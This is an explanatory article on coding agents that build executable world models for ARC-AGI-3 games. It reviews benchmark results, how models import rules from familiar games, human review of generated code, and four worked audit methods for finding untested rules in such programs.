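Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at SingularityNET, built an agent along these lines. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, used OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that can edit files and run programs, with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 as its language model. The agent starts each game with empty templates and works as follows:

1. It writes an engine that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, along with functions that reconstruct a level's starting state and draw any state as a frame.
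2. A replay check runs every recorded attempt through the program and compares the predicted frames with the real ones. The instructions require the agent to run the check after each change.
3. The agent writes a planner that searches for a winning sequence of actions inside the program. A second check tests whether the planner can still win the levels already completed.
4. A plan executor carries out the actions one at a time and stops as soon as a real frame differs from the predicted one.
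5. Between levels, after a lost attempt, and when the agent seems stuck, a fixed script asks it to simplify the program.

The replay check is stricter than transition accuracy. Each frame has 4,096 cells, and a single wrong cell counts as a mismatch. The check covers only the frame after any animation has finished, so an error in the animation alone would pass. When the agent can't explain a visual detail, it can patch it by hand, but the check then prints a warning. Rodionov instructs the agent to treat such a patch as evidence that it is missing a mechanic, an object or a hidden variable.

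On the 25 public games, the agent scored 58.12% and solved 15 games completely with GPT-5.5, compared with 41.29% and eight games with GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved both games that the model had misread in the replays, finishing all six levels of cd82 in 170 actions and all seven of ls20 in 1,600. The ls20 result is weaker evidence because Rodionov had developed the agent mostly on that game.

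The scores do not isolate the effect of the Python model. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and the agent kept its files and conversation throughout a game. Its instructions also gave it useful expectations about the games. In the later version, whose prompts Rodionov printed in full, the agent learns that the game is deterministic, that later levels usually extend earlier mechanics, and that the first level is a simple visual puzzle. These hints do not reveal the rules of any particular game, but they rule out many possibilities that a player without instructions would have to consider.

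Hand-written help can be tailored much more closely to a single game. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with tools built for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Rodionov used the same prompts for every game, which avoids such extreme tailoring.

Individual results varied widely. GPT-5.4 solved four of the six levels of dc22, while GPT-5.5 solved none in 1,586 actions. Rodionov suggests that the agent may have committed too early to a wrong or overly specific model and kept refining it without considering alternatives. Something similar happened to Opus 4.7 in the replays, though its theory was in words rather than a program. Rodionov proposes keeping several competing models and choosing actions that could prove the current one wrong.

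### Simplification against special cases

The simplification step addresses a problem that also came up with the Box Task: a program can pass a replay check by adding an exception for every surprise. The idea behind the step is the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the program that minimises

L(program) + L(data | program)

Here L(program) is the length of the program in bits, and L(data | program) is the number of extra bits needed to specify what the program fails to predict. If a program of length L has prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), the program that gives the shortest total description is also the most probable under Bayes' rule. For programs that reproduce every frame, the second term is zero, so the shortest program is the most probable.

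Suppose a general rule for walls takes 12 units of code, and an exception for one particular square takes 5. The exception is shorter after one surprising collision, but after three collisions at different walls the exceptions take 15 units, so the general rule is shorter. A preference for shorter programs can therefore favour the wrong one at first, and it becomes more useful with data from several levels.

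Rodionov's script sends prompts to simplify rather than measuring length, and their timing roughly fits the example. During the first level, the agent receives one mild request to simplify. From the second level on, it usually receives four requests in a row. The first is to replace case-by-case behaviour with shared rules, and the second is to list everything that looks too complicated or specific to one level. The third is to fit the goal in one short sentence and the mechanics in a few, and the last covers the planner. All the prompts encourage short explanations, and one includes the instruction to "assume the real game mechanics are simpler than the current implementation".

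Another instruction is to remove distinctions that the evidence does not require. If a program treats red cells as deadly and blue ones as harmless before the player has touched either, the agent should drop the difference. But an imported rule can also make a program shorter. "Walls stop everything" is simpler than a rule with an exception for one kind of object, so simplification would keep it until a recorded frame contradicts it. The instruction protects against exceptions and invented details, but much less against a familiar rule that is simple and wrong.

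### Four versions of the agent

Rodionov's first study could not separate the effects of code, simplification and checking. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a simpler agent on the same 25 games. The text version keeps a written description of the rules. The executable version must also maintain a Python model and planner, in any form. The simplification version adds the prompts above, and the checking version adds the fixed templates and replay checks. The plan executor remained in the checking version's files, but the instructions no longer mentioned it.

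All four versions could run Python, so even the text version could write a short script to count cells or search for a path, as long as the script did not require keeping a simulator up to date. The comparison therefore tests the value of maintaining a code world model and provides little evidence about whether code helps in general.

The table gives the average score in percent. "High" and "xhigh" are two settings for how long the model reasons.

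| Model and setting | Text | Executable | With simplification | With simplification and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Using a better model or more reasoning usually affected results more than changing the version of the agent. With GPT-5.5, the text version beat the executable one at both settings. Rodionov argues that writing an unchecked simulator took effort away from solving the game and helped too little to make up for it. A wrong simulator can also mislead a planner, whereas a model working from a description in words can reconsider at each step.

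Simplification raised the score in three settings and lowered it in the weakest, GPT-5.4 at high. Repeated rewriting may hurt performance when an agent has not yet found a stable model, as Rodionov had suspected beforehand. The checking version scored highest in all four settings, beating the next best by 0.6 to 6.8 points. Its advantage may come partly from the templates and helper programs that only this version received.

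Each agent played each game once, and scores on single games vary so much that small differences in the average mean little. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the checking version beat the text version on ten games, lost on ten and tied on five. Its lead of 2.3 points has a standard error of about 7.5. The larger of the two gaps between text and unchecked code, 7.7 points with GPT-5.5 at high, has a standard error of about 5.3. These results are enough to reject the claim that a code world model always helps a great deal, but not to show that it hurts.

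The checking version came first in all four settings, which is better evidence for it than any single margin. If the four versions were equally good and the settings independent, a version chosen in advance would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. The checking version scored an average of 6.8 points more than the text version, but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price. With GPT-5.5, raising the text version from high to xhigh reasoning effort gained 13.7 points and cost about 8% more, so longer reasoning was the cheaper improvement.

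### When checking does not help

In its one severe failure, the checking version with GPT-5.5 at xhigh solved only the first of six levels of r11l, a game on which the text version scored 91% and the simplification version 100%. The checking version scored between 48% and 100% on this game in its other three settings. It also used 1,008 actions on the first level of sk48, where the human baseline is 61, in a block of games that Rodionov discarded after a server restarted.

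Rodionov calls this tunnel vision. He does not report which wrong rules the agent held in either game, though he has published the programs and logs of the main study. The replay check might not have exposed such rules, because if an agent never triggers the mechanic that completes a level, no recorded frame contradicts a program without it.

A later version therefore prompts a struggling agent to review earlier attempts, look for overlooked evidence, form a new hypothesis and state a different plan. The script sends this prompt after a lost attempt if the agent has taken more than 50 actions on the level since the previous prompt. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the average score rose from 74.8% to 82.0%. Rodionov does not credit the prompt with the whole gain, because he also made the game program faster. About 3.1 of the 7.2 points came from the game r11l, which other runs had solved without such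 a prompt.

*Tycho* (2026), by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, examines when a code world model is worth building. In its agent, a language model plays the game in one continuous conversation and can request an executable model from a separate builder. One of the paper's hypotheses is that accurate predictions of the next state do not ensure good play, because the agent must also infer what counts as winning and use the model's advice well. Inferring what counts as winning is especially hard in ARC-AGI-3. A program could predict every frame of cd82 correctly without identifying the pattern in the corner as the target.

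Small models can also do well with throwaway code. ARC Prize gave its June 2026 milestone prize to The Duck, an agent from Tufa Labs that runs on an open 27-billion-parameter model. It writes and runs short pieces of Python as it plays. The team found that the agent did better when the model improvised than when it had hand-made tools, which is consistent with the strong results of Rodionov's text version. The agents in second and third place chose their actions without writing code.

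### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, Rodionov repeated the comparison of text and checking with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model:

| Version | Setting | Score | Levels unsolved, of 183 | Actions | Price-weighted tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | xhigh | 92.3% | 5 | Not reported | 32 |
| Checking | xhigh | 99.0% | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Text | max | 96.0% | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
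| Checking | max | 98.8% | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

The text version at the highest setting completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baselines, which total 17,135. It did so without having to maintain a simulator, simplify anything or run a replay check. Rodionov concludes that none of the three was necessary for this model on these games, although the replay check still gave a slightly better score.

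GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, however, so its training data may include them. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' codes, but a model could still recognise a game from its frames. Models seem to have recognised the two earlier ARC benchmarks in a similar way. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think translated the numbers in a grid into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A model that recognises a game has a correct and very specific prior, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a new game.

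GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its reasoning between actions and summarised older parts of the conversation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of the game cd82 with these settings. No leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score was 7.8% in the official setup and 38.3% with the two settings. That is nearly a fivefold increase, compared with the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

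The replay analysis shows GPT-5.5 misreading cd82 in the foundation's tests, yet the model scored 95% and 100% on Rodionov's text version of the same game. The lack of a Python world model clearly did not cause the misreading. GPT-5.5 may have lacked memory, time to reason or a place to keep notes, and lacking any of these could make a model fall back on the nearest familiar game.

The best evidence on games that are not public comes from GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in a second setup, which preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% in the second setup and 35.2% in the standard one. The two setups measure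 different things, and their results are from the same day, so the gap between them does not show progress over time.

Six months earlier, no leading model had reached 1%. In the second setup, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The semi-private games are much harder to memorise than the public ones, so recall is a less likely explanation for these results.

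Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, published on a small technology site, that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December 2026 with a score of 72.56% and that the winning entries can run offline.

The foundation's description of GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model builds something like a code world model on its own. Its notes use shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves, such as "retract10 to2" for shortening one of the mechanisms in the game s5i5. When it had a sandbox for running programs, it made its own tools for each game without templates like those Rodionov provided, and in more involved runs it wrote small software libraries. For tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a navigation program, added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with the real frames.

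### Whether models still import games

ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra does not revisit the three failure types, so it doesn't show whether the model still mistakes new games for familiar ones. The model's names for its tu93 programs refer to mazes, combat and patrols, which are common video game terms that fit this game. All 16 runs in Rodionov's main study also completed tu93 with scores above 85%, perhaps because the usual expectations about mazes and guards are mostly right for it.

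The most direct evidence comes from *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), which compares recordings of 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games with published runs of language-model agents. The main comparison covers 144 successful human runs and 119 successful runs of three agent systems. One system stores visual memories, and the other two, Schema and OPINE-World, write executable models. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling. The researchers reviewed samples of its labels and found, for example, that 97 of 100 labels for when a player first understood a mechanic were correct.

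Agents and people still compared the games with familiar ones, in 26 of the 119 agent runs (22%) and 37 of the 144 human runs (26%). One agent related lf52 to peg solitaire, in which a piece jumps over another and removes it. Another used Lights Out, in which pressing a cell also switches its neighbours, to understand ft09. These comparisons helped the agents build their models. A person playing bp35 took an object for a teleport pipe like those in Super Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it did not work.

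Every run in this comparison succeeded, so it can't show whether analogies to known games are more common in failed runs. It does show that models can make these analogies and still solve a game, and that people make them about as often. The literal analogies in the earlier replays may have hurt mainly because the models did not give them up.

Liu and colleagues also counted false beliefs about how a game works, excluding tentative guesses. The 119 agent runs contained 593, about five per run, and the agents later corrected 451 (76%). People corrected 11 of 15, but the totals are not comparable because agents write down nearly everything while people say only part of what they think. The agents' other 142 false beliefs had no recorded correction, yet the agents still won. An agent can win while believing a wrong rule if the level does not depend on that rule, as with the teleporting click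 in ka59.

The prior also led the agent systems to correct rules before they had any evidence. They recognised 7% to 11% of mechanics before first triggering them, compared with 4% for people. Some of that lead could come from having seen the public games in training. People more often explored without a definite hypothesis, which may reveal mechanics that no hypothesis would have suggested.

Liu and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include mechanics that defy familiar expectations. ARC-AGI-3 does this only to a limited degree, because its designers deliberately kept gravity, collisions and persistent objects as people expect them. The high scores of 2026 show that language models can learn games that combine familiar rules in unfamiliar ways. They are weaker evidence that models can learn games where players can walk through walls or dropped objects rise.

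## What reading the code reveals and what it hides

Researchers often recommend code world models because people can inspect them. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* points out that a language model predicting each step directly can make a new mistake at every step, whereas a program's mistakes are all in the code once it is written, "where you can audit it". In the paper's tests, programs predicted 24 of 24 twenty-step sequences exactly, and direct prediction got 0 of 24 right. But this advantage depends on someone finding the wrong rules, which takes more than reading the program.

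### What a reader can find

A reader of the code can see the exact condition under which a rule applies. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, had language models write simulators of simple physical systems, such as a cart that rolls along a track into a wall. When the recordings included collisions, OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule for the cart or a similar pendulum in 105 of 111 attempts, a far higher success rate than for the army5x5a tiebreak. In another system, an object froze when it tried to enter a region of the plane, such as a disc. None of 156 programs had the right rule, and the most common substitute was a threshold on a single coordinate. Anyone who knows the region is a disc can spot this error quickly, because a disc depends on both coordinates.

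Names in a program can reveal that the model borrowed ideas from a familiar game. In the ARC Prize replays, GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, and a program based on that theory might have had a function called `bounce_off_paddle`. Such names are only a clue, because GPT-6 Astra's programs for tu93 also used common video game terms, and those terms fitted the game. Special cases are also easy to see, such as the list of single-shape rules in DeepSeek V3.2's program for the Box Task.

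Some rules look wrong but do no harm. In one of Aguilar Martín's systems, the region was an endless strip. Nineteen of the larger model's twenty programs passed the replay check even though they didn't describe the strip, because their rule differed from the true one only in places the object could never reach. A reader comparing the code with the true rules would report an error that cannot affect any plan.

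The code does not show where a rule came from or whether any recording supports it. In Llama 3's CartPole program, the gravity constant came from the prior and the untested limit of 500 steps came from the description, but both appear in the code as plain numbers. A comment could name the source, but the language model writes the comments too, so a reader would still have to check them against the recordings.

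### An evaluation of 410 world models

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested how often a world model that runs correctly also describes the right situation. They gave five language models written scenarios and asked for a formal model of the players, states, actions and transitions, in Python or JSON. The language models received no recordings, so anything in a world model that wasn't in the scenario came from the language model's prior assumptions or from a misreading.

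The evaluation covers 410 first attempts at world models, without repairs, for nine simple games, eleven situations such as sharing scarce resources, and fourteen scenarios that involve cultural norms. A mechanical check tested whether each world model ran and was consistent, for example whether its probabilities added up to one. A structural check compared it with a reference model, and an automated checklist tested for elements it should contain or avoid.

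The structural score combines coverage, the share of the reference's structure that the world model reproduces, with precision, the share of the world model's structure that the reference supports:

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

If the reference has 10 transitions and a world model has 40, of which 8 match, then coverage is 0.8, precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.32.

| Group | Passed the mechanical check | Mean F1 | Passed the checklist |
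|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 134 of 135 | 0.37 | 135 of 135 |
| Situations | 104 of 135 | 0.43 | 105 of 135 |
| Cultural scenarios | 125 of 140 | 0.55 | 133 or 136 of 140 |

(The paper gives both figures for the last entry, and its detailed results add up to 133. The games use a stricter F1 than the other groups, so the column does not rank them.)

Only 28 of the 134 valid game models matched the reference exactly. Precision was lower than coverage for all five language models, so Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the models mostly added structure. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest precision, 0.14, although all 27 of its game models were valid. In one game it added bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which the case rules out, and its world model grew to 101 states. The checklist passed every world model, including this one.

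Language models also omit structure, which qualifies the claim that they mostly add it. Coverage in the games was between 0.31 and 0.56, so by this measure the world models left out about half of the reference. In the situations, four of the five language models had high precision and low coverage, so they mainly omitted things. Differences from the reference are not always mistakes. When Djaffal and colleagues tested their scoring on ten small models written by hand, one scored only 0.68 because its level of detail differed from the reference. They also switched off the language models' reasoning for the games, which probably lowered the scores of the stronger language models.

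In the situations, 105 of the 107 world models that ran without errors passed the checklist. But a world model can mention every expected element and still connect them wrongly, and no human had yet reviewed the checklist results.

### Changing the location

For the cultural scenarios, Djaffal and colleagues compared a description that named the country with one that did not. Naming the country changed the average checklist score by at most 0.02. The structural score fell by 0.14 for Qwen 3.8, 0.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.02 for Claude Opus 5, and rose by 0.01 for Llama 3.3. Djaffal and colleagues also count a decline for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but according to one of the paper's captions, DeepSeek ran only with the country named, and DeepSeek's other figures are estimates based on the remaining models.

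In one of the two scenarios examined under more labels, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. With the label "Crowded India", Llama 3.3 wrote a world of 8 states in which the robot could get from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. With "USA (Native American)", it wrote a chain of 16 states for the same complaint. None of the language models wrote a stereotype, so a search for offensive words would have found nothing, but a planner would have faced different options in the two worlds.

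The output changed along with the label, but these comparisons are weak evidence that the label caused the change, because each condition has only one sample and, in the games, even identical prompts often produced different world models. The labels also specify more than a location. In the other scenario, about seating at a dinner, the endings reported for the version without a location include `human_hr_review` and `complaint_dismissed`. These seem to belong to the complaint scenario, so some files may have been mixed up.

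### How well programmers find errors

The experiments on people reviewing generated code used ordinary programs rather than world models. In the most relevant one, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the result. The programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions as correct but only 49% of incorrect ones as incorrect, about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident in both cases, at around 4 out of 5. Neither programming experience nor experience with language models predicted who did better.

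One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the error.

If people judged the rules of a world model equally well, their approval would mean little. Suppose 90% of the rules in a program are right. A reviewer approves 74% of the right rules and 51% of the wrong ones, so the probability that an approved rule is right is

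0.9 × 0.74 / (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.51) ≈ 0.93

Comments did not make the programmers more accurate. Comments that left out part of the assertion made them less accurate than exact comments did, but more confident than no comment did (4.25 versus 3.99). In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers received a generated solution to a JavaScript problem they had already attempted. Those whose solution had comments copied more of it, whatever their expertise. The experiment measured how much code people adopted, so it does not show whether comments made them miss more errors.

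Labelling code as generated may not make reviewers more careful. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as written by a language model. They looked at the labelled code for longer, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them.

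None of these experiments varied the names of functions or variables, so they cannot show whether clear names raise misplaced trust. Reviewing a world model is probably harder than these tasks in at least one way, because participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues could compare each assertion with a description of the function, while reviewers of a world model may have no complete description of the unfamiliar environment. Reviewers also know the same games and conventions as the language model, so a rule it imports from them is likely to seem natural.

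### Counting how often the data use each branch

Tests on the program can reveal what reading misses. The following ten-line program, invented for illustration, predicts the next state and the reward in a grid game:

```python
def step(s, action):
    target = s.neighbour(action)
    if target.kind == 'wall':
        return s, 0
    if target.kind == 'door' and not s.has_key:
        return s, 0
    if target.kind == 'lava':
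        return s.restart(), -1
    reward = 1 if target.kind == 'goal' else 0
    return s.enter(target), reward
```

The language model received 200 recorded transitions and a description of the game, in which the player must reach the goal and doors need a key. The program it wrote reproduces all 200 transitions. But the player never steps on lava in the recordings, and the language model wrote the usual rule, that lava sends the player back to the start, when lava in the true game is ordinary ground.

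The simplest audit is to run the program on the recordings and count how often each branch determines the result. Suppose the player walked into a wall 34 times, reached the goal 6 times and made 160 other moves. No move used the branches for the locked door or lava, so the recordings contain no evidence for either rule.

The count has to record whether each condition was true, because counting lines alone is misleading. The line that checks for a door ran 166 times, once for every move that did not hit a wall, so a line counter would report it as well tested. But its condition was never true, because the player never tried a door without the key.

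This audit takes little effort and should catch many untested conventions about edges and obstacles. For example, *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) traces much of its method's weak result on Block, a puzzle with a gripper on a row, to the gripper's behaviour at the edge, which the demonstrations did not determine.

### Deleting a branch

The second audit removes one branch at a time and repeats the replay check. Without the wall rule, the program moves the player into walls and gets 34 transitions wrong, so its accuracy falls to 83%. Without the reward for the goal, accuracy is 97%. Removing the lava rule or the rule for locked doors leaves accuracy at 100%.

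An auditor can always delete an untested branch without lowering the accuracy because, as with the army5x5a tiebreak, the programs with and without the branch differ only in situations that no recording contains.

The auditor can also test part of a condition by deleting it. Suppose the player went through a door with the key in three of the 160 ordinary moves. If the auditor removes `and not s.has_key`, every door blocks the player and accuracy falls to 98.5%. The recordings therefore support the claim that a player with the key can pass, but not that a player without it is blocked.

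A branch that passes this test may still be correct, as the door rule is. Deleting it replaces one untested assumption with another. Without the lava rule, the program treats lava as ordinary ground, which is correct in this game but equally untested. The audit shows which rules need evidence, but not what should replace them.

In five of Aguilar Martín's programs, the language model had made up a stop or similar limit that no recording could contradict. GPT-5 models wrote four of the five, and three of those four also passed a second replay check on new recordings. More recordings of the same kind may therefore leave an invented rule untested.

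### Comparing independently written programs

In the third audit, the auditor asks the language model for several programs, each in a new conversation with the same description and recordings. The auditor then runs all the programs on situations that the recordings do not cover and compares their predictions. Wherever two predictions differ, at least one is wrong, and the difference suggests an experiment to try in the real environment.

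Suppose ten programs all stop the player at a locked door and send the player back to the start for touching lava, but only seven subtract a point for touching it. Comparing the programs draws attention to the penalty. The restart is also wrong, but the comparison doesn't reveal this because all ten programs include it.

Agreement is good evidence only if a program is more likely to contain a rule when the rule is true. If each program independently had an 80% chance of including a true rule and a 20% chance of including a false one, agreement among ten would multiply the odds in the rule's favour by 4¹⁰, about a million. But no recording in the example bears on lava. Suppose the language model makes lava harmful in 95% of its programs, whatever the game actually does. Ten programs then agree that it is harmful about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and

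P(all ten agree | lava is harmful) / P(all ten agree | lava is harmless) = 0.95¹⁰ / 0.95¹⁰ = 1

Reading ten programs instead of one reveals more about the language model's prior but nothing more about how lava behaves in the environment, so it doesn't change the odds that the programs are right about lava. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) makes the related observation that the code a language model writes concentrates on recognisable templates.

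Studies of ordinary programs have found many shared errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) collected 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote from one specification for a missile-defence system. All 48 passed 200 tests. On a million further inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. The main cause resembles an imported rule. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the familiar circumcircle, which passes through all three and is larger than necessary when the triangle has an obtuse angle. One faulty function was named `CircleContainsThreePoints`, which suggests the right task.

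A majority vote among three programs still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but could not remove any that two of the three programs shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same problem across twelve language models and 224 programming tasks. If two programs each fail 4 of 20 tests independently, they should share 4 × 4 / 20 = 0.8 failures on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than independence predicts. This rose to 72% on edge cases, where conventions often fill gaps in a world model. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from the same language model. Asking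 for unconventional solutions made little difference.

Using different language models helps, but only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of test questions and 60% on another. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, so better models may not solve the problem.

World models can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the games of Djaffal and colleagues, a language model wrote three structurally equivalent world models in 15 of 45 cases, but they matched the reference in four of those 15. All 120 programs in Aguilar Martín's repeated tiebreak experiment lacked the tiebreak, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed that it was missing.

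### Renaming the objects

The fourth audit changes the names that may have triggered the prior. The auditor replaces `wall`, `door`, `lava` and `goal` with `tile_A` to `tile_D`, and the key with `item_1`. The auditor has to do this throughout the description, the recordings and any helper functions, since a leftover name such as `has_key` would reveal what the objects are. The language model then writes new programs from the renamed material, and the auditor translates the names back and compares the rules.

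In the example, the wall rule should remain because 34 recordings show `tile_A` stopping the player. The door rule should remain because the description still requires `item_1` for `tile_B`. The lava rule has no such support. If the new programs treat `tile_C` as ordinary ground, the old rule probably came from the word "lava". With these invented results, the four audits together give:

| Rule | Times used | Accuracy without it | Do ten programs agree? | Present after renaming? | Likely source |
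|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wall stops the player | 34 | 83% | Yes | Yes | Recordings |
| A door needs a key | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes | Description |
| Lava sends the player back | 0 | 100% | Yes, except on the penalty | No | Prior |
| The goal pays one point | 6 | 97% | Yes | Yes | Recordings |

A renaming test needs several programs for each set of names, because a language model can write different rules even when given the same prompt. Djaffal and colleagues in effect ran such a test when they compared locations, but they had only one program per condition, so their results are hard to interpret.

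A rule that disappears after renaming may still be true, since familiar names often carry correct information. The prior may also be the source of a rule that remains, since the ARC Prize replays show that language models can assume the rules of a familiar game from coloured shapes alone. Renaming also cannot show what lava does in this game, but a single recorded step onto it would.

Counting and deletion cannot reveal a missing rule, such as the army5x5a tiebreak, because the program has no branch for it. The other two audits can reveal it only if at least one of the new programs includes it.
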